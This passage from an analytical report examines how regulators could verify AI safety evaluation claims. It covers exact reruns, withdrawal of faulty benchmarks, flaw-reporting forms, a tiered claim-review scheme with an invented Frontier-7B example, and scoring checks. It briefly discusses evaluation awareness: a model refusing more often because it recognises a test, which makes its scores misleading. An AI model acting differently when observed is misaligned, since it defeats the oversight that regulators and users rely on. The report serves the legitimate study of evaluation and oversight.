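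MIRI proposes this method for agreements between rival countries, but a domestic regulator could use it too. If the developer had logged its setup and all 500 answers, the regulator could rerun the test, and any mismatch would need an explanation. The regulator would no longer have to decide how closely the results should match, but it would still need a copy of the exact checkpoint.

### Withdrawing benchmarks that no longer work

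Reproducing a score exactly doesn't make it good evidence if the benchmark is bad. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that someone has to withdraw benchmarks once they stop being useful. Developers have little reason to do so, since old benchmarks often make their models look better than they are. A benchmark's creators may want to protect their work, or may have stopped maintaining it.

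They list seven grounds for withdrawal:

- Models already score close to the maximum.
- The questions or answers have leaked into training data.
- The test is unbalanced, so a model can do well by always giving the most common answer.
- Too many of the official answers are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
- The test rests on an assumption that no longer holds.
- Words or categories in the test have changed their meaning.

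Wrong answers can be common in benchmarks. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, the popular general knowledge benchmark that Schnabl and colleagues used in their prototype. The study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions had errors. A regulator relying on the virology questions to judge biological risk would have learned very little.

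Withdrawing a benchmark has three stages: assessing it, publishing a report that explains what is wrong with it, and notifying its users. The report should also explain how to interpret old scores and recommend a replacement. A benchmark with a few bad questions may only need a corrected version, but one that tests the wrong thing should be withdrawn.

San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional withdrawal notice for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. The notice is based on real faults. A review had filtered out 68.3% of the tasks it checked, mostly because the instructions were too vague or the automatic checks might reject a correct solution. The notice tells users to switch to SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version, and to stop comparing models by their old scores.

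If a benchmark's creators don't act, a government body could withdraw it, and the creators could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of withdrawn benchmarks that test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their published reports by a deadline.

The proposal sets no thresholds, so two regulators could disagree about whether a 6.5% error rate is too high. A benchmark that is useless for one purpose can also still serve another. If every leading model refuses 99% of a set of harmful prompts, the set can't be used to rank them, but it would still show that a new model is worse if it refuses only 80%. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate lists for different contexts, which would allow for this.

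They also suggest that blocking access to models tested on withdrawn benchmarks would speed up the change. That seems excessive, because a developer that ran a poor test alongside several good ones has done no harm, and the regulator can ignore the poor score.

### Reports from people who find flaws

Benchmarks only cover problems that somebody thought to test for. Users and outside researchers find others, but often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws that were run by companies, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

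Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left other details to a free-text box. A developer trying to reproduce a fault also needs to know the model's version and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. Otherwise the developer might test a website user's report through the API, get a different answer and wrongly dismiss it.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher reporting it, so the form directs those users to the proper authorities. Everyone else must answer six questions and can answer up to 30. The form then produces a machine-readable report and sends it to whichever developers,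 security agencies and databases the reporter chooses.

Sending one report to several companies matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on others' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also proposes centres that pass reports on. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its models. The same paper recommends legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

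Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether their form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also can't make a company respond. But a good flaw report describes a fault that a regulator can replicate with little effort. If a second person can trigger the same fault on the same version, the regulator knows the fault is real, although not how often ordinary users encounter it.

### Public, confidential and restricted evidence

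Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to set stricter rules for papers that claim a frontier model is safe, because they consider such claims the least reproducible in the field. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous capabilities, even in a small model, so that authors could not avoid the rules by staying below the computing limit.

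Authors would have to submit a "claim inventory", a list of every safety claim in the paper and the artefacts needed to check it. For each claim, they would state which checkpoint they tested, under what conditions and with what elicitation, and what remained uncertain. They would also assign the claim to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
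|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not significantly increase risk | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside the team | Background only |

The last column contains the scheme's main rule, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". Under this rule, a claim must be limited to what others can check. A team that can't show its evidence to anyone may still mention the result, but it may not conclude that the model is below a danger threshold or that the evidence supports releasing the model.

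The scheme would start with the inventory, which requires no new institutions. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would try out confidential review on at most five papers, spending 40 to 60 hours on each. From the third year, published papers would carry a label showing which kind of review their claims had received.

### A worked example

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper argues that training the model to refuse dangerous requests brings its help with weapons below a critical threshold. It makes three claims.

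The most important claim is that the model stayed below the threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Publishing the prompts could help an attacker, so this claim goes in the controlled tier. The panel receives the prompts, the scorer's instructions, the score for each prompt, the reasons for the threshold and access to the checkpoint.

In the example, training also raised the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%. (The example says that training "reduces" the rate, which must be a slip.) Anyone can check this result, so it goes in the public tier. The developer also saw no worsening of incidents in 90 days of monitoring, but this evidence stays restricted, so the paper can mention it only as background.

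The panel decides that the evidence adequately supports the main claim, with three caveats. The scorer disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of 200 sampled prompts, and the authors did not allow for this in their result. They also did not test the model as an agent with tools, or check whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

This verdict seems generous. If the scorer made mistakes at the same rate throughout, it misjudged about 190 of the 2,400 answers. Those mistakes might not matter if the model was far below the threshold, but they could reverse the conclusion if it was close, and the example doesn't show how close it was. The test also used only simple prompts, without tools or worked examples, so a skilled attacker might get much more out of the model.

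The panel also misses a problem that the inventory should have exposed. The authors ran the weapons test on a version of the model with weakened refusals and its other safeguards switched off. If that version still stayed below the threshold, the result can't support the paper's main argument that refusal training kept the model there. A regulator reading only the panel's verdict would not notice this, so the inventory should always accompany the verdict.

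### Dangerous tests, reluctant companies and captured reviewers

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that the most important test materials are too dangerous to share. They reply that experts in other fields already review sensitive material in confidence. Medical ethics boards see patients' data, for example, and security teams study software flaws before anyone publishes them. Researchers who cannot arrange even confidential review have to narrow their claim.

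That reply works well for reassuring claims, but the rule would also apply to a claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If a team found that a model could help build a weapon but couldn't safely show anyone how, NeurIPS would treat the warning as background. That is acceptable for a conference, but a regulator may have good reason to act on a warning that is probably false, if a needless response would do much less harm than a missed danger. A regulator that adopts this scheme should therefore discount unverifiable reassurances much more than unverifiable warnings.

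Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit their best work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. They add that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't satisfy even confidential review. However, they give no figures on how much companies value that legitimacy. Developers also announce many safety results in reports released with new models, and NeurIPS doesn't review those reports.

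STREAM, a standard for those reports that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, sets out how developers should report their evaluations, beginning with chemical and biological risks. Vishwarupe and colleagues aligned their inventory with it. A reporting standard makes it easier to see what a developer left out, but a developer can describe a test in full and still report the wrong score. A regulator can require more than a conference or a voluntary standard can, because a developer that wants to sell its model can't take it to another venue.

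The third objection is that few people are qualified to judge a weapons test, and many of them have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude from the panel academics with recent funding from a frontier developer and anyone who had written a paper with the authors under review in the past five years. The panel would also keep a record of who opened the files and publish its reasoning.

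These rules would make capture less likely, but they would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers. To increase capacity, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose sharing the work among government institutes, academic laboratories and independent evaluators such as METR. But the rules on conflicts of interest don't cover an evaluator's dependence on developers for access. An evaluator that rejects one claim may worry about losing access to the next model. A legal right of access like the AI Office's would remove much of that worry.

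### Checking the records when nobody can rerun the experiment

In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) make a less ambitious proposal for ordinary conference papers. They examined papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and they put the typical share at 40% to 50%. Salunkhe and colleagues found code for 77% of NeurIPS 2025 papers in their survey, so the measured share evidently depends on how researchers look for code.

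One proposal is based on the view that conferences are unlikely to make authors publish their code, since companies often refuse for legal or commercial reasons. Reviewers would instead make two checks that don't require it. They would compare the paper with the logs that most machine learning software can record automatically during an experiment. They would also run the scoring program on the model's saved answers to see whether the score matched the one in the paper.

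Each paper would then receive a public rating for each check, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent". Five experienced reviewers tried out the scoring check, which took them about five minutes with a short program and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. Safety tests would probably take closer to the longer time, because their scoring is often complicated.

A regulator could apply this to the 94% claim now. The developer would hand over the 500 answers and the scoring program, but not the model. The regulator could confirm that the program counts 470 refusals, then read some of the answers to check whether they are refusals. This would expose a scorer that relies on apologies to identify refusals, which an attestation alone would not.

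The checks would not show that the answers were genuine. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet accept that authors could forge them, and that matching logs don't rule out cheating with the test data. A dishonest developer could also submit the best of ten runs. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that the checks would at least catch honest mistakes and make fraud harder to excuse. That benefit is modest, but Singapore's first mathematics score in the 2024 joint test resulted from an honest mistake of this kind.

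### What each proposal would catch

| Proposal | What someone has to reveal | To whom | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit | The model and the test, both encrypted | A protected machine; the public sees only hashes and the score | An invented score, or a secretly changed model or test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the model, and a proof | The customer or regulator | A result from a different model, or a calculation that broke the rules |
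| Exact rerun | The model, its inputs and outputs, and details of the setup | The auditor | Outputs that the stated model did not produce |
| Log and scoring checks | Logs, the model's answers and the scoring program | Reviewers, then the public | Mistakes in scoring, and figures that don't match the records |
| STREAM | A description of each test | Readers of the developer's report | Missing information about how the developer tested the model |
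| Three-tier scheme | Prompts, scoring rules and checkpoint details | The public or a confidential panel | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence |
| Benchmark withdrawal | Known faults in a benchmark | Developers, regulators and the public | Continued use of a test that no longer works |
| Flaw reporting | A fault and how to trigger it | Developers, agencies and databases chosen by the reporter | Problems that planned tests missed |

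Some of these proposals can make up for each other's weaknesses. If the protected machine signed all 500 answers as well as the final score, a regulator could be sure that the answers were genuine and then check the scoring itself. Someone would have to see the answers, so for a weapons test they would have to go to a confidential panel. Flaw reports could also supply evidence for withdrawing a benchmark. If users repeatedly get harmful answers from a model that scored 99% on a refusal test, the test is probably missing something.

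The technical proposals are weakest against evaluation awareness. If a model refuses more often because it recognises the test, its score will be misleading, but the hardware will still sign it, the exact rerun will reproduce it and the scoring check will confirm it. Flaw reporting is the only proposal in the table that draws on how the model behaves with real users, so it is a useful check on the others, even though anyone can file a report and many reports will be wrong.
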